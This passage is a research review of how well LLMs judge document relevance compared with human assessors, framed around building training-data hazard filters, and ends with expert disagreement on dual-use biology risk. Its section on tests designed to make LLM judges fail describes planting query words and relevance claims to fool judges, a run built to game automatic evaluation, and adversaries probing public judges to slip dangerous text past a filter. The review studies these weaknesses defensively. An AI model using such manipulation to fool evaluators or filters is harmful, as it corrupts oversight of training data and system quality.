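Some of the difference came from inferences that UMBRELA made and the assessors did not. For a query about the Roman general Marius, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a document that described him through a series of clues without naming him, and the assessor rejected it. Such inferences might help a hazard filter flag text that describes a dangerous method without naming it. In another case, UMBRELA accepted a page on recycling batteries and light bulbs for a query about electronic devices, which looks more like too broad a definition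 of "electronic devices".

Filtering reduced the assessors' pools by about 40%, but the rankings from filtered and post-edited labels did not appear to agree with the fully manual ranking any better than UMBRELA's did. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that keeping people involved added cost without obvious benefit. The evidence is fairly weak because each method was used on different topics.

Their conclusion also applies only to rankings, not to the individual labels that a filter depends on. The assessors who post-edited UMBRELA's grades lowered 182 passages from "perfectly relevant" to "highly relevant" and raised 75 from "related" to "perfectly relevant". Neither kind of collaboration could catch relevant passages that UMBRELA had graded 0, because the assessors never saw them.

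No second person judged the same topics, so the results don't reveal whether UMBRELA disagreed with NIST's assessors more than another human would have.

### Re-rankers as judges

Prompting a large model is expensive at the scale of training data, so it matters whether smaller models can judge relevance well enough. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo et al., 2026) tests this with re-rankers, which score the results of a first search against the query and reorder them to improve the ranking. It uses eight re-rankers, with 220 million to 32 billion parameters, as judges for the 2019 to 2023 Deep Learning tracks. Some re-rankers produce the word "true" or "false", which can serve as the label. For the others, Meng and colleagues used a cutoff to convert the score into a label.

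The re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40% to 50% of the comparisons. The best family, Rank1, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its kappa with the assessors was between 0.38 and 0.48 when it answered directly. The smallest model, monoT5-base, had a kappa of only 0.24 to 0.39. Larger models were not consistently better, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Rank1 agreed with the assessors more often than the two larger versions on three of the five tracks.

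The best cutoff sometimes differed between tracks. For the re-ranker RankLLaMA-13B, the best cutoff for one of the ranking measures was about 5 on the 2022 track and about 0 on the 2023 track. A developer who tunes a filter's cutoff on one set of documents and applies it to another could have the same problem.

Each judge also tended to give the highest scores to search results that it or a model from the same family had re-ranked. Such an error can change the ranking of systems because it doesn't affect them all equally.

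### Judging from summaries

In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) tried to save money by shortening the text to be judged. GPT-4o summarized each passage in about 80 or 120 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model then judged the summary with UMBRELA's prompt. When GPT-4o was the judge, agreement with the human labels hardly changed. Its yes/no kappa was 0.52 with and without 80-token summaries on the 2019 track, 0.49 with them and 0.48 without on the 2020 track, and 0.40 either way on the TREC 2024 collection. Tau for nDCG@10 stayed between 0.89 and 0.94.

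Judging 20,277 passages from the TREC 2024 collection cost $35.10 with the full text, or less than a fifth of a cent each, and $22.50 with 80-token summaries. The lower price excludes the cost of having a model read the full text and write the summaries, so summaries save money mainly when several judges or tasks reuse them. Summaries are also riskier for hazard judgments, because they keep the main ideas but may leave out the technical details that would make a text useful to an attacker.

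The choice of model mattered far more than the summaries. In the experiments by Mohtadi and colleagues, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B had a lower yes/no kappa than GPT-4o in every condition, and its kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. Farzi and Dietz (2025) had already run the unchanged UMBRELA prompt on other models, including smaller open ones, in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*

Long documents pose a different problem. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked models to highlight every relevant passage in a collection of Wikipedia articles where people had already done so. The models struggled when only a small part of a long article was relevant, or when the relevant parts were scattered. A dangerous paragraph in an otherwise harmless review article would be one such case.

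### A legal collection with four experts

*NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) provides the human comparison that the TREC 2024 study lacked, though on a small scale. Four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts independently judged the relevance of the court's own rules and regulations to 46 queries on a three-grade scale, producing labels for 812 query-document pairs. Three models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4, then judged the same pairs. Each model used two prompts, one that asked for a grade and one that asked for a short reason before the grade, making six LLM annotators.

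Fernandes and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a two-grade disagreement as worse than a one-grade disagreement. Agreement was 0.55 to 0.73 between two experts, but only 0.32 to 0.53 between an expert and an LLM annotator. The LLM annotators agreed with one another at 0.63 to 0.91, so a majority vote among them would probably keep many of the errors they share.

The next table gives the tau between each annotator's ranking of 15 search systems and the reference ranking, which is based on the average of the four experts' grades. P@10 and R@10 are the precision and recall of the top ten documents, and MRR (mean reciprocal rank) depends only on how early the first relevant document appears.

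| Measure | Six LLM annotators | Four experts, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| P@10 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.67–0.90 |
| R@10 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.16–0.92 |
| nDCG@10 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.54–0.94 |
| MRR | 0.83–0.94 | 0.77–0.92 |

Voorhees's convention treats two rankings as equivalent if tau is at least 0.9. The LLM annotators often reached this level for nDCG@10 and MRR, but never for P@10 or R@10. Fernandes and colleagues advise against using LLM labels when an evaluation relies on precision or recall, the two measures a filter's developer most needs.

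Relying on one human was no safer, since one expert's labels moved the system that should have ranked first for R@10 down to 12th. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because the two with the lowest taus had left 99 and 87 pairs unjudged. The collection also has only about 6.5 relevant documents per query, so a single label can change R@10 a lot, and eight of the 15 systems are versions of the same keyword formula.

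### Significant differences between systems

Researchers who compare two search systems usually test whether the difference could be due to the choice of topics. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) examined whether LLM labels lead to the same conclusions as human labels in these tests in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4's labels for topics that no assessor had judged in the 2019 to 2023 Deep Learning tracks. They ran a significance test on every pair of submitted runs, once with the human-judged topics and once with the GPT-4 topics.

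GPT-4's labels reproduced 80% to 98% of the significant differences between systems found with human labels. But they also produced significant differences for 54% to 94% of the pairs that had none under the human labels. This was partly because GPT-4 had labeled more topics (157 compared with 43 in 2019), and a test with more topics detects smaller differences. With equal numbers of topics, the false positive rate fell to between 36% and 72%, and GPT-4's labels reproduced 68% to 94% of the significant differences found with human labels. Otero and colleagues also found weaker agreement about the best systems.

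These false-positive rates are hard to interpret because the two tests used different topics. Two sets of topics would give somewhat different results even if people had labeled both, and the study didn't include that comparison. When Faggioli and colleagues compared labels for the same topics, GPT-3.5's labels separated 65% of pairs of runs, compared with 72% for human labels, using mean average precision. So it isn't clear that LLM labels generally exaggerate differences. Still, a developer who uses them to choose between two filters should be cautious when one scores only slightly higher.

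### Leniency and random error

A simple rate of agreement hides the direction of the errors. Suppose an expert calls 30 of 100 documents relevant, and three judges each disagree with the expert about 20 documents:

| Judge's errors | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both directions | 10 | 10 | 67% | 67% |
| Only lenient | 20 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| Only strict | 0 | 20 | 100% | 33% |

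All three judges agree with the expert on 80% of the documents, but they would behave very differently as filters. The lenient judge deletes 50 documents and misses no target documents, while the strict one leaves 20 target documents in the data. If a judge gives graded scores and its errors go in one direction, a developer can often reduce them by moving the cutoff. If the errors go both ways, moving the cutoff only trades one kind of mistake for the other.

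Fernandes and colleagues report two numbers that make it possible to separate the directions. The mean error (ME) is the average difference between the model's grade and the experts' mean grade, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the sign. If $u$ is the average upward error and $d$ the average downward error, then ME = $u - d$ and MAE = $u + d$, which gives

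$$u = \frac{\text{MAE} + \text{ME}}{2} \qquad d = \frac{\text{MAE} - \text{ME}}{2}$$

With the simple prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an ME of 0.08 and an MAE of 0.46, so it erred in both directions ($u$ = 0.27, $d$ = 0.19). GPT-5-mini had an ME of 0.47 and an MAE of 0.60, so its upward errors totalled about eight times its downward ones ($u$ = 0.535, $d$ = 0.065). Some of the absolute error is unavoidable, because the experts' mean often falls between two grades.

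Disagreement among the experts can't explain all of the models' leniency. Of the 360 documents that every expert who judged them called irrelevant, GPT-5-mini gave 175 a higher grade and DeepSeek gave 82 a higher grade. However, the models saw only the text, whereas the experts also saw titles and summaries.

LLM judges can also be stricter than human assessors. GPT-3.5 accepted fewer passages than the assessors in 2023. Saha and colleagues found that some models accepted too many documents, while larger and more modern ones accepted too few. Whether a judge is lenient or strict can also depend on the grade used as the cutoff for relevance. On the 2019 track, Mohtadi and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave 53% of the full passages a grade of at least 1, which counts as related, compared with about 45% for the assessors. It gave only 20% a grade of at least 2, which counts as an answer, compared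 with 27% for the assessors.

The same model can be too lenient on one collection and too strict on another. Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, tested Jev, a model released in September 2026 that returns structured decisions instead of text. On the legal collection with four experts, it graded 35% of the documents too high and 10% too low. On Ulysses-RFCorpus, a collection of legislative proposals with one expert per document, it graded 15% too high and 20% too low. A developer who corrected for the leniency on the first collection and applied the same correction to the second would have made the errors there worse.

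Jev's weighted kappa was 0.52 and 0.65 on these two collections. It was 0.68 and 0.82 on two others where an LLM had produced the reference labels, but agreement with those labels partly measures how similar the two models are.

### High tau with modest kappa

The studies' own tables show how little a good ranking reveals about the labels behind it:

| Judge | Track | Kappa, yes/no | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
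| Rank1-14B (Meng and colleagues) | 2022 | 0.42 | 0.94 (mean average precision) |
| UMBRELA (Upadhyay and colleagues) | 2023 | 0.42 | 0.91 (nDCG@10) |
| monoT5-base (Meng and colleagues) | 2019 | 0.39 | 0.88 (mean average precision) |
| Llama-3.1-8B with 80-token summaries (Mohtadi and colleagues) | 2020 | 0.22 | 0.90 (nDCG@10) |

The most striking result came from Llama, which gave a grade of 2 or 3 to 58% of the passages, while the assessors gave those grades to about 15%. If a developer had deleted everything Llama graded 2 or 3, at least three quarters of the deletions would have been mistakes. Yet Llama's grades ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the assessors' grades did, probably because the extra passages it graded as relevant raised every system's score.

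How closely the rankings agree depends on the measure. With the same labels, tau for mean average precision was only 0.60. That measure uses yes/no labels, and Mohtadi and colleagues counted every grade above 0 as relevant, so Llama labeled 70% of the passages relevant, while the assessors labeled 32% relevant. This fits Carterette and Soboroff's finding that liberal assessors disrupt rankings more than conservative ones do.

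A higher kappa doesn't guarantee a higher tau. On the 2023 track, UMBRELA had a slightly higher kappa with the assessors than Rank1-14B (0.42 compared with 0.39) but a lower tau for mean average precision (0.85 compared with 0.91). In the Brazilian study, DeepSeek made the smallest errors on single documents but had the lowest taus for MRR.

Because Fernandes and Pereira published the full counts, it is possible to work out how Jev's labels would have performed as a filter. The table takes the reference labels as the truth, and the taus are for nDCG@10:

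| Collection | Tau | Documents to remove | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rules, four experts | 0.92 | Partially or fully relevant | 54% | 89% |
| Legal rules, four experts | 0.92 | Fully relevant only | 52% | 60% |
| Legislative proposals | 0.93 | Partially or fully relevant | 76% | 82% |
| Legislative proposals | 0.93 | Fully relevant only | 81% | 59% |

By Voorhees's convention, both rankings are equivalent to the human ones. But a filter meant to remove the fully relevant documents would have missed about 40% of them in both collections, and almost half of the documents it removed from the legal rules collection would have been removed by mistake. In these collections, 37% and 51% of the judged documents were at least partially relevant. Target documents would be much rarer in a web crawl, which lowers precision, although most of the other documents there would also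 be easier to reject.

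## Tests designed to make LLM judges fail

Critics of LLM judges have tested how they perform when a search system contains a similar model, and when somebody writes a document to influence the judge's label. Agreement with human assessors on ordinary documents doesn't show how a judge performs in either case. Much of the argument is about TREC 2024, where Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o's labels, made with the UMBRELA tool, could replace the human assessors' labels to rank search systems.

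### The dispute over TREC 2024

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024, last revised January 2026), Clarke and Dietz reanalyzed the same data and rejected that conclusion. They accept that the two sets of labels rank the systems similarly overall, with a tau of 0.89, but note that Faggioli and colleagues had already found a tau of 0.86 in 2023 and still advised against replacing people. In their view, the fresh queries of 2024 ruled out memorized labels as the explanation for the agreement but didn't address the other objections.

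The two rankings differed near the top. The run that came first under UMBRELA's labels would have come fifth under the assessors' labels, and the assessors' winner came sixth under UMBRELA's. Another run, uwc1, came fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the assessors'. Clarke's team had built it to exploit automatic evaluation:

1. The team pooled the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs.
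2. GPT-4o graded every passage in the pool, using the prompt from Faggioli's study.
3. GPT-4o then compared the passages with the highest grades in pairs.
4. The team ordered the passages by these comparisons and broke ties with the grades and the preliminary rankings.

UMBRELA also used GPT-4o but with a different prompt, so keeping a judge's prompt secret may be little protection.

For its second run, uwc2, the same team used an LLM judge to re-rank the track's baseline run. This moved the baseline from seventh to third place under UMBRELA's labels and from ninth to fourth under the assessors', so building an LLM judge into a search system can produce real improvements. But no one could have known from UMBRELA's scores alone that uwc2 was a good run and uwc1 a mediocre one.

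### Agreement among the best systems

Saha and colleagues warn that tau falls to around 0.51 when only the 20 best systems are compared. They cite Clarke and Dietz, who calculated this figure from the TREC 2024 data after selecting the top systems by the assessors' labels. At 0.51, the two sets of labels rank 24% of the pairs of systems differently, or roughly 46 of 190.

Some drop in tau is inevitable when weak systems are removed, even if the judge is equally accurate for all systems. Tau gives every pair of systems the same weight, and removing the weak systems removes the easy pairs, in which a weak system is compared with a strong one, and leaves the close ones.

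A simple model shows how much of the drop this could explain. Suppose that $n$ systems are evenly spaced in quality, and that the judge's error in the difference between any two systems follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ steps. The judge then reverses two systems that are $d$ steps apart with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected tau is

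$$1 - \frac{4}{n(n-1)}\sum_{d=1}^{n-1}(n-d)\,\Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

Setting $\sigma$ to 6 reproduces the overall tau of 0.89. The same value then predicts the rest:

| Systems compared | Tau found by Clarke and Dietz | Tau in the model |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Top 60 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.86 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Most of the fall appears in the model too, even though its judge has no special weakness with good systems. The rest could be chance, since the assessors had judged only 27 topics and Clarke and Dietz give no error bars. Alternatively, the best systems may be closer together than the model assumes. Two human assessors would probably also agree less about the top 20, but nobody judged these topics twice.

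The 0.51 figure is weak evidence that LLM judges are worse at judging good systems, and better evidence that a tau of 0.89 is a poor guide to how well they rank systems of similar quality.

### The ceiling argument

Soboroff (2024), who works at NIST and co-wrote the TREC 2024 comparison, objects to LLM judges on principle in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. He argues that finding relevant documents and judging them are the same problem, because both are predictions of relevance. An evaluation treats one set of predictions as the truth and scores the others against it.

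His proof starts from the usual scoring formulas, which give the highest score to a ranking that puts every document labeled relevant ahead of every other document. If a system finds a relevant document that the judge wrongly rejected, its score falls. A system that is better than the judge will therefore score lower than a copy of the judge.

Soboroff concludes that LLM labels can't measure progress beyond the model that made them, and that a better model released later will score below the old one. This is true if the old model itself is among the systems compared. But the proof doesn't show that other systems will come out in the wrong order. Suppose a judge labels 80% of documents correctly, and we score four systems by how often their yes/no labels match the judge's:

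| System | Labels that are correct | Labels that match the judge's |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 100% | 80% |
| Good system, errors unrelated to the judge's | 90% | 74% |
| Weaker system, errors unrelated to the judge's | 80% | 68% |
| Copy of the judge | 80% | 100% |

The judge puts the first three systems in the right order, although it is worse than two of them, and misplaces only the copy. The ceiling distorts the ranking most when a system shares the judge's errors.

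Soboroff acknowledges that the argument also applies to human labels. A second assessor scored against the first would fall short of 100%, and he regards claims of "super-human" scores on such benchmarks as measurement error. But the LLM that makes the labels is often also a component of the search systems under test, which a human assessor normally isn't.

He allows some exceptions. A model can serve as a judge if it knows more about relevance than the systems it scores, for example after training on human labels for the test topics. A model might also help catch an assessor's mistakes. LLM labels may also be useful as noisy training data, which is close to how a developer uses them to build a filter.

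### Judges that share a model with the system

Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every TREC 2024 team had added the UMBRELA judge to its system. They re-ranked each run by UMBRELA's labels and scored the new runs with the same labels. Tau between these scores and the assessors' fell to 0.63 for the top 60 systems, 0.44 for the top 20 and −0.40 for the top 5. For five systems, −0.40 means that the two sets of scores put seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders. Twelve systems had nDCG scores above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 under the assessors'.

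In the same simulation, re-ranking by UMBRELA's labels consistently improved the runs according to the assessors. The labels were good for selecting passages, but not for evaluating systems that had already used them to do so.

Teams don't have to copy the judge for this to happen. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, compared seven LLM re-rankers with "oracle" rankings on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. They made the oracles from the human labels, one in perfect order and others with deliberate mistakes, and had Google's Gemini models judge all of them. Some of the nDCG@10 scores for 2019 were:

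| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle in perfect order | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Oracle with the top and bottom results swapped | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Re-ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored all seven LLM re-rankers above the perfect oracle in both years. Six of the seven used older Google models, so the higher scores weren't limited to re-rankers built on Gemini. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias toward LLM-based rankers.

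However, part of the reversal may come from the experiment's design. The perfect oracle scores so well under the human labels because it copies them, including any mistakes. On the same 2019 collection, the ordering that Parry and colleagues made from new human labels scored only 0.81 against the original ones. A second human judge might therefore also have preferred some of the re-rankers to the oracles, but Balog and colleagues did not have one.

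Comparing the oracles only with one another is more informative. Every difference between them was statistically significant under the human labels, but the three larger Gemini judges' orderings had a tau of only 0.60 with the human ordering in 2019 and 0.87 in 2020.

Meng and colleagues found a purer case of self-preference when they used two re-rankers, RankLLaMA-7B and the larger RankLLaMA-13B, as judges. Each ranked itself first and the other second. This is almost unavoidable, because each model sorted the documents by the same scores it then turned into labels.

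A filter can have the same problem. If a developer trains a small classifier on one LLM's labels and tests it on other documents labeled by that LLM, the test measures how well the classifier imitates the LLM but can't reveal the errors the two share.

LLM judges might also prefer text written by LLMs, which would matter for recent web data. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite passages from 4,000 query-passage pairs and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro did not tend to grade the rewrites higher. This result is reassuring but covers only one pair of models, both from the same family.

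### Planted words and instructions

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) noticed that passages LLMs wrongly accepted often contained the words of the query. To test whether the words themselves caused the errors, they inserted queries, whole or as scattered words, into strings of random words and into real passages that both the assessors and the model had rejected. Adding the query should not make either kind of text relevant. They ran nine models from four companies, each with three prompts.

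With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 26% of the random texts that contained the full query. GPT-4o made this mistake much less often. The models generally made more errors on real passages than on random words, probably because the passages were readable and loosely related to the query.

Alaofi and colleagues also began each text with a sentence asserting that the text was relevant, but this worked less well than planting query words. Most of the large models rejected every random text and made only small errors on the real passages. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) reports that inserted content can mislead search systems and re-rankers as well as LLM judges.

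An LLM judge's agreement with people only partly predicted how well it resisted planted text. Across combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between Cohen's kappa and the average error was −0.68 for planted query words and −0.58 for planted instructions. The simplest prompt had good kappa but was substantially easier to fool. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but the conclusion about kappa doesn't depend on them.

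Saha and colleagues found less evidence that query words mislead a judge. Among non-relevant documents that search systems had ranked highly, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of relevance correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the BM25 score, which measures shared words. But to be ranked highly, most of these documents probably shared many words with the query, and a narrow range of scores lowers the correlation, as it does for tau among the top systems. Planting query words in documents is also a more direct test of their effect.

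Alaofi and colleagues conclude that a "not relevant" label is more reliable than a "relevant" one. For their better models, 82% to 98% of the "not relevant" labels were correct, compared with 39% to 69% of the "relevant" labels. But GPT-4o's figures with the simplest prompt imply a recall of about 67%, so a filter using its labels would still have missed a third of the relevant passages. A filter using labels from Cohere's Command-R+ would have missed about 1%, but only because the model labeled 84% of all passages relevant.

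### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A judge can also give a correct label without finding the part of the document that makes it correct. Saha and colleagues tested for this on more than 10,000 relevant Wikipedia articles across 120 topics. They gave each model six worked examples, had it extract the relevant parts of a new article, and measured how much of the extract the assessors had also highlighted.

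| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Highly ranked non-relevant articles rejected | Precision of extracts | Recall of extracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90–94% | 30% | 46–56% | 60–71% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61–72% | 78–80% | 53–62% | 67–84% |

Llama accepted 70% of the highly ranked non-relevant articles, although its results look excellent on the relevant articles alone. With one set of examples, it also extracted more than half of the article in 81% of cases on the 2009 topics. Recall does not penalize extracting too much, so a model that extracts everything always has perfect recall.

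On articles where both models had failed badly, GPT-4o-mini's extracts had a precision of 15% to 25%. Choosing examples in which only a small share of the article was relevant raised precision to as much as 34%. Such examples might also help a hazard judge find a dangerous paragraph in a long review article.

*Right for the Right Reason?* doesn't fully answer the question in its title. The models labeled the articles and extracted the text in response to separate prompts, so the extract may not be what led to the label. Saha and colleagues also had little data on how well two people would agree on the highlights. Still, a developer could use the same method to check whether a hazard judge flags a paper for its dangerous details or only for its subject.

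### TREC Auto-Judge

Most of these tests used old collections, which models may have memorized, and old search systems. TREC Auto-Judge is an attempt to test LLM judges on new material every year. Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, in *TREC Auto-Judge*, proposed the following schedule:

1. In August, other TREC tracks collect the answers that their participants' systems have produced.
2. In September, the organizers remove the names of the teams and release the answers before anyone has judged them.
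3. By October, other teams submit LLM judges or the labels those judges have produced.
4. In November, NIST releases the human assessments, and the organizers measure how well each judge agrees with them, both on single answers and on the ranking of systems.

The LLM judges finish before the human labels exist, so no model can have trained on those labels. Dietz and colleagues planned to add adversarial tests in the second year and, later, a way to predict when a human needs to decide.

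Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Judge*, released pilot data from three TREC 2025 tracks and the results of some simple judges. The systems here write reports or answers with citations, so the judges grade whole answers instead of retrieved documents. One judge used no LLM at all and combined keyword matching with the length of the answer. The others used Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen2.5 72B:

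| Track | Tau, no LLM | Tau, LLM judges | Top-weighted tau, LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGUN (reports on whether a news article is credible) | 0.53 | 0.40–0.43 | 0.34–0.36 |
| RAG (answers with citations) | 0.26 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.21–0.33 |
| RAGTIME (reports with citations) | 0.25 | 0.47–0.54 | 0.21–0.28 |

Top-weighted tau gives more weight to mistakes in ranking the best systems. All these values are far below the 0.9 that LLM judges often reach on retrieved passages, though judging a whole answer is harder and the models are older. On DRAGUN, the keyword judge had a higher tau than both LLMs, but its top-weighted tau was lower, at 0.27.

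The RAGTIME results need particular caution, because a Llama model produced the track's official scores.

### The defenders' replies

Human labels are noisy too, and people are also influenced by matching words. Alaofi and colleagues found that most of the strongest models agreed with assessors about as well as people had agreed with one another in earlier studies, although those studies used other collections. This is a good defense of LLM judges against a demand for perfect labels, but a weaker one against the problem of shared errors, because different assessors make partly different mistakes, while a single model can repeat the same mistake across a whole corpus.

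Another reply is to combine judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, the vote is still right 80% of the time. The LLM annotators in the Brazilian legal study agreed with one another more than with the experts, so the real gain may be small.

Combining judges that check different things looks more promising. On RAGTIME, Farzi and colleagues raised tau from 0.47 to 0.58 by combining Qwen's relevance grades with Llama's check of whether the cited documents supported each sentence. Saha and colleagues describe a method by Takehi and others that uses a few human labels to estimate how confident a model is, so people judge only the uncertain cases.

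The most practical defense of LLM judges is that a cheap signal may be better than none. Farzi and colleagues, who have their own concerns about LLM judges, give this as a reason the judges have spread so quickly. The argument is strong for filtering, because people can't read hundreds of millions of documents. But a wrong label can delete a useful document, so whether the signal is better than none depends on how many harmless documents the developer is willing to lose.

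Clarke and Dietz's results count against using an LLM to measure success, but they also support defenders of LLM judges, because the assessors preferred the runs that UMBRELA had re-ranked. A filter uses the LLM to select documents, so the circularity objection applies mainly to how the developer tests the filter.

### Failures with and without an adversary

Most people who write web pages aren't trying to influence a training filter. For their text, the main risks are that a judge flags harmless pages because they share vocabulary with a dangerous subject, or misses a short dangerous passage in a long document. A developer can also make a test circular without any bad intent, by using the same model to label the data and check the result. Planted instructions matter much less, although some pages contain repeated search terms meant to attract search engines. Experts can estimate how common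 these errors are by labeling a random sample of the corpus.

A random sample is far less useful against an adversary, who can look for the few documents the judge gets wrong and produce more like them. If the judge is a public model with a public prompt, the adversary can test each document before posting it.

Alaofi and colleagues tried to make irrelevant text look relevant. Against a hazard filter, that attack would cause the developer to delete harmless documents. Someone who wants dangerous text to stay in the training data needs the filter to make the opposite error and judge that text irrelevant. Showing that a judge resists planted query words is not evidence that it would resist this second kind of attack.

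The adversary could also be the filter's supplier. Like the team behind uwc1, a supplier who knows which model will grade the filter can tune it to that model's labels, which will raise the filter's score whether or not it removes more dangerous text. Grading the filter on expert labels the supplier has never seen would remove this incentive.

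## How far experts and models agree on what is dangerous

Experts disagree about what is dangerous, so their labels are an imperfect check on an automated hazard filter. When experienced reviewers rated four real biology projects, their ratings varied about as much as students' did. Language models agree poorly with experts when they give a single score for harm, but much better when they answer narrower questions. Agreement is difficult partly because people use "dangerous" for several properties of a text.

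### Topic, hazard and influence

A text's topic, hazard, and influence are separate properties that a single label can conflate. Influence here means whether training on the text would make a model better at helping someone do harm.

For a harmless illustration, suppose a developer wants a model that can't help anyone bake sourdough bread:

| Text | About sourdough? | Helps someone bake it? | Improves the model's help? |
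|---|---|---|---|
| A history of San Francisco's bakeries | Yes | No | Hardly |
| The ten-thousandth copy of a standard recipe | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| A chapter on wild yeasts that never mentions bread | No | Slightly | Possibly |

A topic filter would delete the history and the recipe, while a hazard filter would delete only the recipe. Neither would delete the chapter on yeasts, although that chapter might be what lets the model explain why a loaf didn't rise. A document's influence on the model also depends on the rest of the data. Deleting one of ten thousand copies of the recipe changes almost nothing, but deleting all of them might change a lot.

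Biosecurity specialists already distinguish between a question's topic and how dangerous the answer would be. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) divide biological knowledge into three sets in *BioTIER*, a test of which biology questions models refuse. They recommend excluding from training data only a very narrow set that could contribute to a catastrophe. Verified researchers should have access to a wider set covering dual-use research of concern (DURC), the US policy term for life-science research that could readily be misapplied to cause serious harm. Everything else should stay open, including harmless questions about subjects that sound risky, such as virology and biosafety.

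Fifteen experts wrote the 542 questions in BioTIER, and each question needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. The test therefore shows that experts can agree on selected examples, but not how often they would agree about a randomly chosen biology text.

Lists of regulated organisms are a common shortcut for judging hazard. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that safety tests should instead look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to make a pathogen more transmissible. A list is easy to apply consistently, but it mostly identifies the topic of the work, so it will include harmless work on listed organisms and miss dangerous work on unlisted ones.

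Influence is harder to label because it depends on the model. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) estimates it from gradients, which describe how training on a text would change the model's parameters. The method starts with examples of unsafe output. If $L(t)$ is the model's loss on an unsafe output $t$, one small training step of size $\eta$ on a text $z$ changes that loss by about

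$$\Delta L(t) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L(t) \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

A lower loss means that the model is more likely to produce $t$, so the texts to remove are those with the largest dot products, whatever their topic. The basic version of this method often works poorly for long outputs, a problem the paper tries to correct.

Texts that state a fact aren't always the ones that teach it to a model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), extra training on documents that stated a fact changed the model's predictions much less than extra training on documents an influence method had picked, even for the largest model tested. But the influential documents stated the fact more often as models grew, so hazard labels may be a better guide to influence in larger models.

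A yes/no label can also hide differences in how much each example influences a model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies training examples that make a model misbehave more generally, which is a different problem from dangerous knowledge. WildGuard, a safety classifier, labeled the bad examples "unsafe", but the probabilities behind its labels still held a lot of information about which examples were worse.

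### Expert reviews of four projects

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, measured how far people agree about DURC. They recruited 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students in 2021 and used past projects from iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. Each participant could review up to four projects:

1. The participant read a background packet of four to eight pages.
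2. They answered questions, adapted from US government guidance, about possible harms and benefits.
3. They rated the project's overall DURC risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).
4. They decided whether to recommend each of eight measures, from more training to stopping the project.

Between 8 and 11 experts and 27 to 30 students rated each project.

| Project | Experts who would stop it | Other results |
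|---|---|---|
| Using insects to deliver protective viruses to crops | 2 of 8 | Experts agreed on 50% of the measures, the lowest figure |
| Building proteins with non-standard amino acids | None | Average risk close to that of the insect and psilocybin projects |
| Improving a fungus that kills cockroaches | None | Lowest average risk: 1.60 from experts, 2.32 from students |
| Producing the psychedelic drug psilocybin in bacteria | 1 of 8 | Average risk 1.80 from experts, 3.50 from students; experts agreed on 70% of the measures, the highest figure |

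For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five levels. Greene and colleagues expected experts' ratings to vary less than students' because experts share more knowledge, but found no evidence that they did. The experts' estimates of how much synthetic biology research could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

On average, two experts who reviewed the same project agreed on 60% of the measures, which is close to chance. Experts recommended an average of 2.43 of the eight measures, or about 30%. Two people who each picked 30% of the measures at random would agree on 0.30² + 0.70² = 58% of them, so kappa is only about 0.05. This calculation is rough because it averages over all projects and measures, but it suggests that one expert's recommendations do little to predict another's. Agreement was higher, at 81%, on whether to modify or stop a project,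 mainly because few experts wanted to do either.

US policy requires institutions to review potential dual-use research of concern in groups of at least five. If a share $p$ of all experts would stop a project, the chance that a random group of five includes none of them is $(1-p)^5$. That chance is 24% for the insect project ($p$ = 2/8) and 51% for the psilocybin project ($p$ = 1/8). Two panels could therefore reach different decisions just because their members differed.

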